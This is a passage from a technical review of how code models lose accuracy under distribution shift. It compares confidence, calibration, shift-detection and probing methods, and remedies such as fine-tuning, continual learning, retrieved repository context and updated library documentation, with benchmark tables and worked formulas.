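The simplest measure of confidence is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the model gives to its top answer. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling adjusts this probability by dividing the raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. For example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the top answer a probability of 84% with $T = 1$ and 63% with $T = 2$, but the top answer stays the same. Researchers choose $T$ on familiar code that the model did not train on.

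The four averaging methods from the Code Llama comparison can also measure uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble measure how much their predictions vary. Mutation testing counts how many altered copies of the model give a different answer, and Dissector checks whether successive layers increasingly favour the model's final answer.

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested all of these except the ensemble on their naming and completion networks. Li and colleagues later tested all six on Code Llama.

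### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts $n$ answers into $K$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_k) - \text{acc}(B_k)\big|$$

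Here $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$. Suppose a model completes 100 calls. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.90, and 45 of these (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.55, and 20 of these (50%) are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. On a new project, the confidence might stay the same while the number of right answers falls to 36 in the first group and 16 in the second. The ECE then rises to 0.24, but a user couldn't detect the shift from the confidence, because it hasn't changed.

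A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence can be used to find its errors. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 65% and was right 65% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same confidence.

On Code Llama, temperature scaling, dropout and mutation testing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) most. The ensemble reduced it slightly, and Dissector did not help. Li and colleagues plot calibration errors of up to about 16%, but they average these over time, project and author shift, so their results do not show which shift harms calibration most.

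### Finding wrong answers

Confidence predicted the 2021 networks' errors fairly well on familiar code, but the best way to measure it depended on the network. In completion, the plain softmax probability had an AUROC of 84% to 86%. In naming, its AUROC ranged from 56% to 87%, compared with 75% to 90% for dropout and 73% to 94% for Dissector.

In code completion, confidence estimates from dropout were no better than chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network having only one layer. Another possible cause is that their settings list no dropout for this network, so it may never have been trained with units switched off.

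They also conclude that softmax confidence works poorly when a model's accuracy is low, but their figures contradict this. The Spring model named 28% of methods correctly, and its softmax probability detected errors with an AUROC of 82%. The Presto model named 47% correctly, but its AUROC was 61%.

Error detection became less reliable on shifted code. With Code Llama, the AUROC for completion ranged from roughly 75% to 95% and fell as the shift grew stronger. Dissector did best, and the ensemble remained relatively reliable. Mutation testing sometimes did worse than the plain softmax probability.

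### Finding shifted code

Shift detection in the 2021 experiment was close to chance. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five methods.

| Shifted code | Naming (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 releases | 49.04–50.97 | 49.48–54.98 |
| 2019 releases | 49.71–51.00 | 47.35–50.88 |
| 2021 releases | 50.46–51.61 | 43.08–50.95 |
| Gradle | 47.82–54.28 | 50.06–57.07 |
| Hadoop | 50.96–67.90 | 50.08–58.52 |
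| Elasticsearch | 49.33–58.71 | 50.02–59.72 |
| `martijnvg` | 49.74–50.93 | 50.03–59.88 |
| `s1monw` | 55.38–59.42 | 49.85–52.99 |
| `kimchy` | 53.61–60.06 | 50.11–59.71 |

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods are sensitive to distribution shift, especially when the shift is large. The naming results for authors fit this conclusion, since detection was at chance for `martijnvg` and better for the two authors on whose code accuracy fell sharply. Other results do not fit:

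- In naming, all five methods detected Hadoop better than Elasticsearch, although accuracy fell more on Elasticsearch.
- In completion, the average AUROC over the five methods fell from 51.0% on the 2016 releases to 48.4% on the 2021 releases, when it should have risen.
- Mutation testing had its best completion result for any author, 59.88%, on the code of `martijnvg`, where accuracy barely changed.

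The methods respond to some shifts, but none is reliable enough to decide whether a single function is unfamiliar.

### Why harm and detectability can differ

Low figures for shift detection are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a detector finds errors perfectly, giving every wrong answer the same high score and every right answer the same low score. If the model is right on a share $a$ of familiar inputs and a share $b$ of shifted inputs, the detector's AUROC for finding the shift is

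$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{a-b}{2}$$

The first term is the chance that the familiar answer is right and the shifted one is wrong. The second covers ties, which count as half. The AUROC therefore exceeds 50% by only half the accuracy loss, in percentage points.

For the naming losses of 2021, this perfect error detector would score 63.3% on Hadoop, 60.4% on `s1monw`, 61.2% on `kimchy` and 50.4% on the 2021 releases. The best real methods scored 67.90%, 59.42%, 60.06% and 51.61%, respectively. Real confidence scores also vary among right answers and among wrong ones, so real methods can do better or worse than the formula. The near-chance results do not show that confidence was useless, because the models already made many errors on familiar code and low confidence was common there too.

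Unchanged code also limits how well a detector can identify later releases. If 10% of a release is new and the rest looks like familiar code, even a detector that recognises all the new code has an AUROC of only $0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 55\%$.

Some harmful changes don't show in the model's input. For example, a model trained before PyTorch's developers replaced `torch.gels()` would go on suggesting it as confidently as before. Conversely, a detector could notice a project's unfamiliar local variable names even when the model copies them correctly from nearby lines.

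A detector that is weak on single functions could still work on a whole project. With 1,000 familiar and 1,000 new functions, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 1.3 points if the functions are independent, so a true value of 55% would be distinguishable from chance. A team could then tell that the new project differs, but not which suggestions are wrong.

### Detectors in contest programs

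Hu and colleagues tested four detectors with the convolutional network on CodeS. The next table ranks ten shifts by how much they reduced accuracy and shows how well the softmax probability detected each one.

| Shifted programs | Dataset | Accuracy loss (points) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New programmers | Python75 | 0.06 | 48.20 |
| Unusual syntax | Python800-S | 0.12 | 49.74 |
| New programmers | Java250-S | 3.02 | 53.72 |
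| Later submissions | Python75 | 4.87 | 57.90 |
| New programmers | Python800-S | 10.28 | 58.10 |
| Unusual syntax | Java250-S | 10.78 | 60.32 |
| Unusual tokens | Java250-S | 23.16 | 68.65 |
| Unusual tokens | Python800-S | 25.44 | 64.47 |
| Unusual syntax | Python75 | 25.81 | 77.89 |
| Unusual tokens | Python75 | 36.46 | 82.82 |

With one exception, AUROC is higher where the loss is larger. Detection was best on Python75, probably because the network was right on about 97% of familiar programs there, so uncertain answers on them were rare.

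The more elaborate detectors did worse. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a program's internal vector lies from those of the training programs, and Outlier Exposure trains a new network for detection. Both scored between 46% and 62% on these ten shifts. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax scores, reached 83.23% for new programmers on Python75, where accuracy hardly changed. But it also scored 62.83% on a random split with no shift, so its high score is hard to trust. On Python800-S, it scored 13.13% for programs that solved entirely new problems, so it usually rated the new programs as more familiar than the old ones.

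Shi and colleagues ran nine detectors on five pretrained models. Averaged over models and datasets, the detectors' AUROC was 51% to 53% for new programmers, 50% to 57% for later programs, 54% to 66% for unusual tokens and 54% to 59% for changes in syntax. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, they flagged 5.0% to 15.6% of shifted inputs, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

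The team emphasises that every detector's AUROC stayed below 59% for syntax changes, even though such changes cut accuracy by 12.62 to 15.69 points. But the accuracy losses come from Python75 alone, while the AUROC is an average over all the classification datasets, including Python800-S, where syntax changes slightly raised accuracy. Detection on Python75 may have been better than this average. By the formula above, even a perfect error detector would score only 56% to 58% for losses of this size, so a low AUROC is expected despite the substantial loss.

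In code search, the shift that did more harm was also easier to detect. The detector used the highest similarity between a description and any candidate function, and the model ranks its answers by the same similarity. Replacing tokens made search much worse, and the detector's AUROC was 87.28%. Rewriting the code's structure hardly changed search, and the AUROC was 50.48%. A warning signal may therefore work best when it measures the information that the task depends on. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the description, the code or both can shift in tasks like this, so a detector may have to check both.

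### A very different project

To test shift detection with Code Llama, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on BigCloneEval, a Java tool for evaluating detectors of duplicated code, and tested it on Ruoyiplus, a Java system for managing web applications. They did not use their time, project and author datasets. The KL divergence between BigCloneEval and Ruoyiplus was 3.44, compared with at most 1.99 in the other experiments. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting Ruoyiplus and its total running time relative to that of the plain softmax probability. Where the team tried several scores for one method, the table shows a range.

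| Method | Completion (%) | Naming (%) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 69.99 | 59.63 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 70.68 | 60.18 | 2 |
| Dissector | 73.63–74.89 | 66.73–68.62 | 3 |
| Ensemble | 63.78–66.53 | 61.92–63.97 | 50 |
| Dropout | 69.25–73.12 | 64.84–67.79 | 94 |
| Mutation testing | 77.24–78.25 | 73.80–75.38 | 124 |

Mutation testing detected the unfamiliar project best but was poor at finding errors. The ensemble was good at finding errors, but in code completion it detected the project less well than the plain softmax probability did. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a team needs to detect unfamiliar projects or find errors. The methods would probably score lower on an ordinary new project, and these results are weak evidence of how they would perform on a new author or a later release.

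Most of the ensemble's running time went into training, which is needed only once. Five models should take only about five times as long as one to answer, though they need five times the memory if all of them stay loaded. Mutation testing took long because it used 100 altered models for each type of alteration. Dropout's running time is harder to explain, because dropout required only ten runs of the model per input. Dissector offers the best trade-off between finding errors and running time, since it was among the best methods for finding errors and took three times as long as the baseline.

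### Withholding uncertain answers

A model can abstain, or withhold an answer, when its confidence is low. Suppose 70 of 100 suggestions are right, and an editor hides the 30 least certain ones, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are right. Of the 70 that remain, 60 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 86%. But the programmer no longer sees 10 correct suggestions.

When Code Llama withheld its least confident answers, F1 on the rest rose, even under the strongest shifts. It reached a given F1 with the fewest answers withheld when confidence was measured by the ensemble or Dissector. In completion, F1 approached 100% as the model withheld more. In naming under the strongest shifts, F1 stayed below about 70% even when the model withheld nearly everything, so some of its most confident answers were wrong.

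Li and colleagues withheld predictions for a fixed share of each test set. A code editor must instead show or withhold each suggestion as it comes, using a confidence threshold that its developers probably set on familiar code. If the model becomes overconfident after a shift, that threshold will let through more errors than intended.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. After a shift, the standard method often falls short of that rate. The paper addresses this by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompt. Its experiments use general exam questions, so they don't show how well the remedy would work on code.

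### What the internal states of newer models add

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* tests whether a model's internal states reveal errors better than its stated confidence does. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs for each problem and then judged each program correct or incorrect. The researchers tried to predict, without running the code, whether each program was correct and whether the model had judged it correctly.

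The researchers compared the model's confidence with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside one layer. A second probe, the value probe, uses only six directions within that layer. The researchers found these directions by copying part of the model's internal state from its run on one program into its run on another and checking whether the verdict changed to match. The table gives AUROC with the probes trained and tested on programs in the same language, then in different languages.

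| Model | Signal | Is the program correct? (%) | Is the verdict correct? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 75.9 → 75.5 | 64.4 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 87.8 → 79.0 | 76.1 → 66.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Value probe | 86.1 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 72.8 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 69.6 → 69.1 | 54.2 → 53.6 |
| gpt-oss | Probe | 85.9 → 69.3 | 77.4 → 66.8 |
| gpt-oss | Value probe | 84.6 → 66.6 | 71.3 → 64.6 |

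In a familiar language, probes of the internal states gave much better warning than confidence did. In a new language, the probes lost much of this lead, and for gpt-oss programs they lost all of it. The warning from confidence barely changed, presumably because it doesn't depend on a classifier trained on one language. The value probe kept more of its lead on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, but not on those of gpt-oss.

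Much of what the probes detected was the difficulty of the problem. In a familiar language, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's internal state before it wrote any code scored 89.1%, while one that read the state after it had processed the finished program scored 88.6%. Given two programs for the same problem in a new language, the methods picked the correct one only 58% to 64% of the time. They are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks need testing than for choosing between two solutions.

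In the experiment, a probe trained on practical library tasks was worse than the model's own confidence at predicting which of Qwen3-Coder's solutions to contest problems were correct, with an AUROC of 69.7% compared with 81.5%. The experiment changed the programming language or the type of problem, so it does not show how well probes work on a later release, a new project or a new author's code.

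## How much retraining and added context recover

Training a model on new code, or adding relevant code to its input, recovers anything from almost none of the lost accuracy to all of it. The amount is also evidence about the cause. If a few examples from a new project raise accuracy on the rest of that project, the model lacked information that the examples contain. The share of the loss that a remedy recovers is

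$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{shifted}}}{s_{\text{familiar}} - s_{\text{shifted}}}$$

where $s_{\text{familiar}}$ is the score on familiar code, and $s_{\text{shifted}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the scores on shifted code before and after the remedy. If a model scores 50% on familiar code and 40% on a new project, and extra training raises the second score to 46%, then $R$ is 60%.

### A few examples from the new project

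In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023) grouped JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet by organisation, project and folder, using folders to represent modules. They tested CodeT5, Codex and ChatGPT on 8 organisations, 15 projects and 10 folders, none of which were in the training portion. The models had to write a comment for a function (summarisation) or write the function from its comment (generation).

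Any examples help a model a little, because they show what kind of answer to give. To separate this effect from the benefit of seeing the new code, the team compared eight examples from the test group with eight random examples from elsewhere. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on the examples and included the examples in the prompts for the other two models. The table shows scores with random examples first, then with examples from the test group. The generation scores are CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares syntax trees and data flow.

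| Model | Task | New organisation | New project | New module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Summarisation (BLEU) | 4.53 → 13.14 | 4.35 → 12.68 | 3.58 → 14.39 |
| Codex | Summarisation (BLEU) | 6.73 → 20.72 | 6.84 → 19.00 | 7.17 → 20.34 |
| ChatGPT | Summarisation (BLEU) | 6.48 → 7.54 | 6.58 → 9.15 | 5.47 → 7.47 |
| CodeT5 | Generation (CodeBLEU) | 13.39 → 14.54 | 14.19 → 16.15 | 15.23 → 14.67 |
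| Codex | Generation (CodeBLEU) | 16.82 → 23.87 | 17.47 → 24.64 | 16.82 → 25.73 |
| ChatGPT | Generation (CodeBLEU) | 12.70 → 15.55 | 13.19 → 15.81 | 12.95 → 15.17 |

In summarisation, Codex scored 12 to 14 points lower with random examples than with examples from the same group, a relative loss of 64% to 68%. Eight example functions cannot contain most of the names in a project, so they probably helped mainly by showing how the project's programmers phrase comments. ChatGPT gained less from same-group examples, partly because it often declined to answer when an input was vague, and those responses scored zero.

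New modules were no easier than new organisations, but the modules tested were all folders from projects absent from the training portion, because CodeSearchNet puts each project in only one part of its split.

CodeT5's low scores with random examples also exaggerate the loss, because this version had seen only eight examples of the task. Arakelyan and colleagues therefore tried multitask training, in which one model learns from all the training projects together, and meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that are easy to adjust with a few examples. Without further examples, neither method matched a model that had seen a few examples from the new group.

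Retrieved examples worked much better. For each test function, the team searched the training portion for the four most similar functions, all from other groups. With these in its prompt, Codex scored 19.1 to 21.7 BLEU in summarisation, about the same as with eight examples from the test group. In generation it scored 25.6 to 27.8, as good as or better than with those eight examples. CodeT5, after multitask training and fine-tuning on retrieved examples, reached 19.1 to 23.5 BLEU.

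Much of the missing information was therefore available in other projects, but only in functions similar to the test function. When Codex received examples chosen for the whole group instead of for each function, its scores fell by 6 to 9 points. Some retrieved functions were near-copies of test functions, so a project with few near-copies in other projects would benefit less. Retrieval also helped less when the test functions came from another dataset, The Vault, although both datasets come from GitHub.

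### Three ways to train on new code

The simplest way to update a model is to keep training it on new code alone. This lowers the loss on new code, $L_{\text{new}}$, but may change parameters that the model uses for old code. Researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy "catastrophic forgetting".

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing important parameters:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

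Here $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of parameter $i$ before the update, $F_i$ is an estimate of its importance for the old data, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay instead mixes stored old examples into the new training data:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the model's old knowledge but limits how much it can learn from the new code. Shi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 when they compared the three methods in 2026. They chose shifts that had consistently reduced performance, trained on 80% of the shifted examples and tested on the other 20%. The table gives CodeBERT's accuracy in recognising contest problems and CodeT5's scores in the other tasks.

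| Task and shift | Test data | Before | New data only | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, unusual tokens (accuracy) | Shifted | 82.61 | 85.87 | 84.60 | 84.27 |
| | Old | 92.99 | 92.61 | 92.65 | 92.87 |
| Contest problems, unusual syntax (accuracy) | Shifted | 81.52 | 81.97 | 82.07 | 82.43 |
| | Old | 93.59 | 93.51 | 93.55 | 93.65 |
| Python code search, unusual tokens (MRR) | Shifted | 34.01 | 71.56 | 71.60 | 71.49 |
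| | Old | 64.42 | 81.25 | 81.26 | 81.22 |
| Bug repair, unusual syntax (exact match) | Shifted | 11.04 | 22.79 | 22.88 | 23.31 |
| | Old | 21.90 | 24.80 | 27.88 | 27.54 |
| Java to C# translation, change of language (CodeBLEU) | Shifted | 41.91 | 67.83 | 67.88 | 61.57 |
| | Old | 86.89 | 52.86 | 55.70 | 72.17 |

On contest programs, the best method recovered 31% of the loss from unusual tokens and 8% of the loss from unusual syntax. In code search and bug repair, every method recovered more than 100% of the loss, so training must have done more than reverse the effect of the shift.

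The way the team built those two tests may be part of the reason. The shifted examples are automatic rewrites of the old test functions, so a model trained on 80% of them had already seen rewritten versions of most of the old test set. This probably explains much of the 17-point rise on old data in code search. The shifted scores do not have this problem, but the "before" score covers all the shifted functions, while the later scores cover only a fifth of them. If the model had fewer functions to rank in the later tests, the search was also easier.

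The methods differ clearly only in translation. Training on new data alone raised the score on shifted data by 25.9 points but lowered the score on old data by 34.0. Replay raised the shifted-data score less, by 19.7 points, but lowered the old-data score by only 14.7.

Shi and colleagues also tried to improve replay by measuring which groups of examples had the most distorted internal vectors and giving those groups a larger share of the training data. In code search, RoBERTa's MRR rose from 57.40 with ordinary replay to 66.16. But this left more examples from the easier groups for testing, and the team chose the settings using test scores, so the reported gain is probably too high.

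### Learning one library after another

A model in use for years needs many updates. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, simulated repeated updates with Java functions from five areas: general utilities, security, Android, web programming and Google's Guava library. They pretrained two small transformers from scratch on over nine million methods that used none of these functions, to ensure the functions were new to the models.

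Before any further training, the GPT-2-style model chose the right function in 72.88% of calls to familiar functions and 40.82% of calls to unseen ones, a loss of 32.1 points, or 44%. The relative loss ranged from 26% for security to 67% for Android. The experiment does not measure time shift directly, because some of the unseen functions may be harder to predict for other reasons and the order of the areas by loss does not follow their release dates.

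Weyssow and colleagues then trained the model on the five areas in turn. The next table shows results for a harder task, writing the whole call with its parameters. The first column of figures gives the average drop in accuracy on the first four areas, measured from just after the model learned each one to the end of training.

| Training method | Average loss on earlier areas (points) | Accuracy on Guava, the last area (%) |
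|---|---|---|
| New data only | 10.6 | 44.87 |
| EWC | 10.6 | 45.71 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 5.0 | 43.14 |
| RWalk | 3.8 | 41.22 |
| Replay of 200 stored examples | 8.3 | 43.65 |
| All data so far | gain of 4.5 | 31.35 |

EWC did not reduce forgetting. Synaptic Intelligence and RWalk reduced it by half or more. Like EWC, they penalise changes to important parameters, but they estimate importance during training. Replay helped only a little, perhaps because 200 examples are few compared with the 47,213 in the first area's training set alone.

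Retraining on all the data so far appears to eliminate forgetting, but the model learned little about Guava, where its accuracy rose from 30.71% before any training on the five areas to 31.35% at the end. The measure of forgetting also favours a method that learns little at first, because it has less to forget. On web code, the reported averages imply that the model trained on all the data finished at about 30%, while the model trained only on new data finished at about 39% despite forgetting 5 points.

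### Why *CodeS+* reports limited benefits

*CodeS+* (2026), an expanded version of Hu and colleagues' benchmark, reports that existing fine-tuning remedies, including Core-Set, have limited benefits. Core-Set selects a small but varied set of examples to represent a larger one. These limited benefits seem to conflict with the large gains in code search and bug repair.

The results agree more closely when the task is the same. On contest programs from the original CodeS, Shi and colleagues' best methods gained only 0.9 and 3.3 points, although they trained on most of the shifted data. A small selection of examples would probably help even less. The accuracy of pretrained models had also barely changed on new programmers or later dates, so there was little to recover.

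In code search, by contrast, the model has to connect new words in the code with an English description, and labelled examples supply those connections. The examples Arakelyan and colleagues used also contained comments from the same project or code very similar to the test function. Fine-tuning probably helps most when the new examples contain part of the answer, and less when only the program's form has changed.

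### Supplying the repository's code

A model can also receive missing information at the time of use, with no change to its parameters. *CARET* (2026) describes the usual procedure for code completion. A search program uses the code before the cursor, $X_l$, to find relevant passages in the repository's other files, and joins them into a context $C$. The model $\mathcal{M}$ then produces its completion $\hat{y}$ from both:

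$$\hat{y} \sim \mathcal{M}(\cdot \mid C \oplus X_l)$$

where $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. For the delivery company's line `depot.`, the context might contain the `Depot` class, including `pendingParcels`. In the experiments of *CodeRAG* (2025), models without any such context did worst in every setting.

The best evidence on private code comes from the company behind the messaging service WeChat. In *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 100 C++ functions selected by senior developers, and searched 1,669 internal projects for code to add as context. They compared two kinds of context: the definitions of functions that the unfinished code mentions, and whole functions similar to the unfinished one. They found similar functions by matching words or by comparing vectors from a neural network.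 The table gives CodeBLEU scores for five models.

| Model and parameters | No added code | Definitions | Similar functions, by words | Similar functions, by vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 24.42 | 37.28 | 47.78 | 46.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.02 | 39.64 | 49.80 | 53.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 38.05 | 42.23 | 55.76 | 60.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 35.23 | 42.24 | 55.14 | 60.28 |
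| CodeLlama, 70 billion | 22.50 | 11.60 | 19.17 | 16.26 |

DeepSeek-V3's score rose by 25 points, or 71%, when it was given similar functions. The smallest model in the table outscored DeepSeek-V3 when only the smaller model had added code, so on this company's code the missing information mattered more than model size. Similar functions helped more than definitions, presumably because they show how the company's programmers use their own tools. But CodeLlama's score fell with every kind of context, so a team should test its own model before adding context.

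Yang and colleagues did not run the completed code, and CodeBLEU measures resemblance to the original, so a model that copies the general form of a similar function may score well with code that does not work. The experiment also has no matching test on public code, so it shows that the added context helped but not what share of the accuracy lost in the change of project it recovered.

### Outdated context and library documentation

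Code added to the prompt has to be current to help. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, collected 17 cases in which programmers had changed the parameters of a function in one of five Python projects. Without context, one of 17 completions used the function correctly. When the prompt contained only the old version, Qwen2.5-Coder called the outdated form in 15 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. When it contained only the new version, neither model called the outdated form, and GPT-4.1-mini got 15 of 17 right.

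Supplying both versions of the code, in either order, prevented most of the errors. The sample is small. The prompts also told the models to rely on the supplied code, so outdated context would probably do less harm in ordinary use. A team that searches its repository for context should still update the search index whenever the code changes.

For outside libraries, the equivalent remedy is current documentation. In Ashik and colleagues' tests, this documentation considerably raised the share of working examples, as a description of the missing function did in LibEvoBench. Asking the models to reason and then check their answer against the documentation helped further. Among answers that used the updated function, the share that ran rose from 66% to 74%, calculated from the individual results. But on the 128 modified functions, two of the 11 models did worse with the full documentation than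 with a short description of each change. CodeLlama-13B fell from 44 working examples to 17, and GPT-4o mini fell from 94 to 87. With the self-check, CodeLlama-13B produced 77 and GPT-4o mini produced 96.

### Which remedy suits which shift

| What has changed | What the model lacks | Remedy with the best support |
|---|---|---|
| The project, with its own functions and names | The rest of the repository | Current repository code in the prompt |
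| The project's way of writing comments | Examples of its comments | A few examples, in the prompt or for fine-tuning |
| An outside library | The current functions and parameters | Documentation in the prompt, with a check of the answer |
| The vocabulary of a whole task, as in code search | Links between new names and descriptions | Training on labelled new examples |
| The author, within a familiar organisation | Mostly code on the new subject | Fine-tuning on the organisation's code, which helped more than the author's own |
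| The structure of contest programs | Unclear | None of the tested methods recovered much |

Adding context suits frequent changes better than retraining does, because updating a search index takes much less computation than training a model and causes no forgetting. Retraining makes more sense when the same new patterns recur in most inputs, or when no short passage contains the necessary information. It also requires correct answers for the new code, which are easy to get for code completion, but a project without comments has no examples for training comment generation.

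### When a loss is too small for retraining

Retraining pays off only if the gain on new code outweighs any loss on old code. If a share $q$ of future inputs is shifted, and retraining adds $g$ points on those inputs and removes $f$ points on the rest, average accuracy rises when

$$q > \frac{f}{f + g}$$

In Shi and colleagues' translation test, training on new data alone is worthwhile only if at least 57% of future inputs are shifted, and replay only if at least 43% are. For unusual tokens in contest programs, where accuracy on old data fell by only 0.4 points, training on new data alone is worthwhile if at least 10% of future inputs are shifted.

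Before this calculation, a team should check that the loss is larger than random variation, for instance by training the model several times or comparing two random test sets. The tiny losses of pretrained models on new programmers in CodeS would fail this check. The 2021 losses of at most 1.16 points on later releases are a weak reason to retrain, since a few updates to Weyssow and colleagues' models caused several times as much forgetting.

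If a model loses accuracy only on library functions that have changed, adding their documentation to the prompt is a better first remedy than retraining, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.
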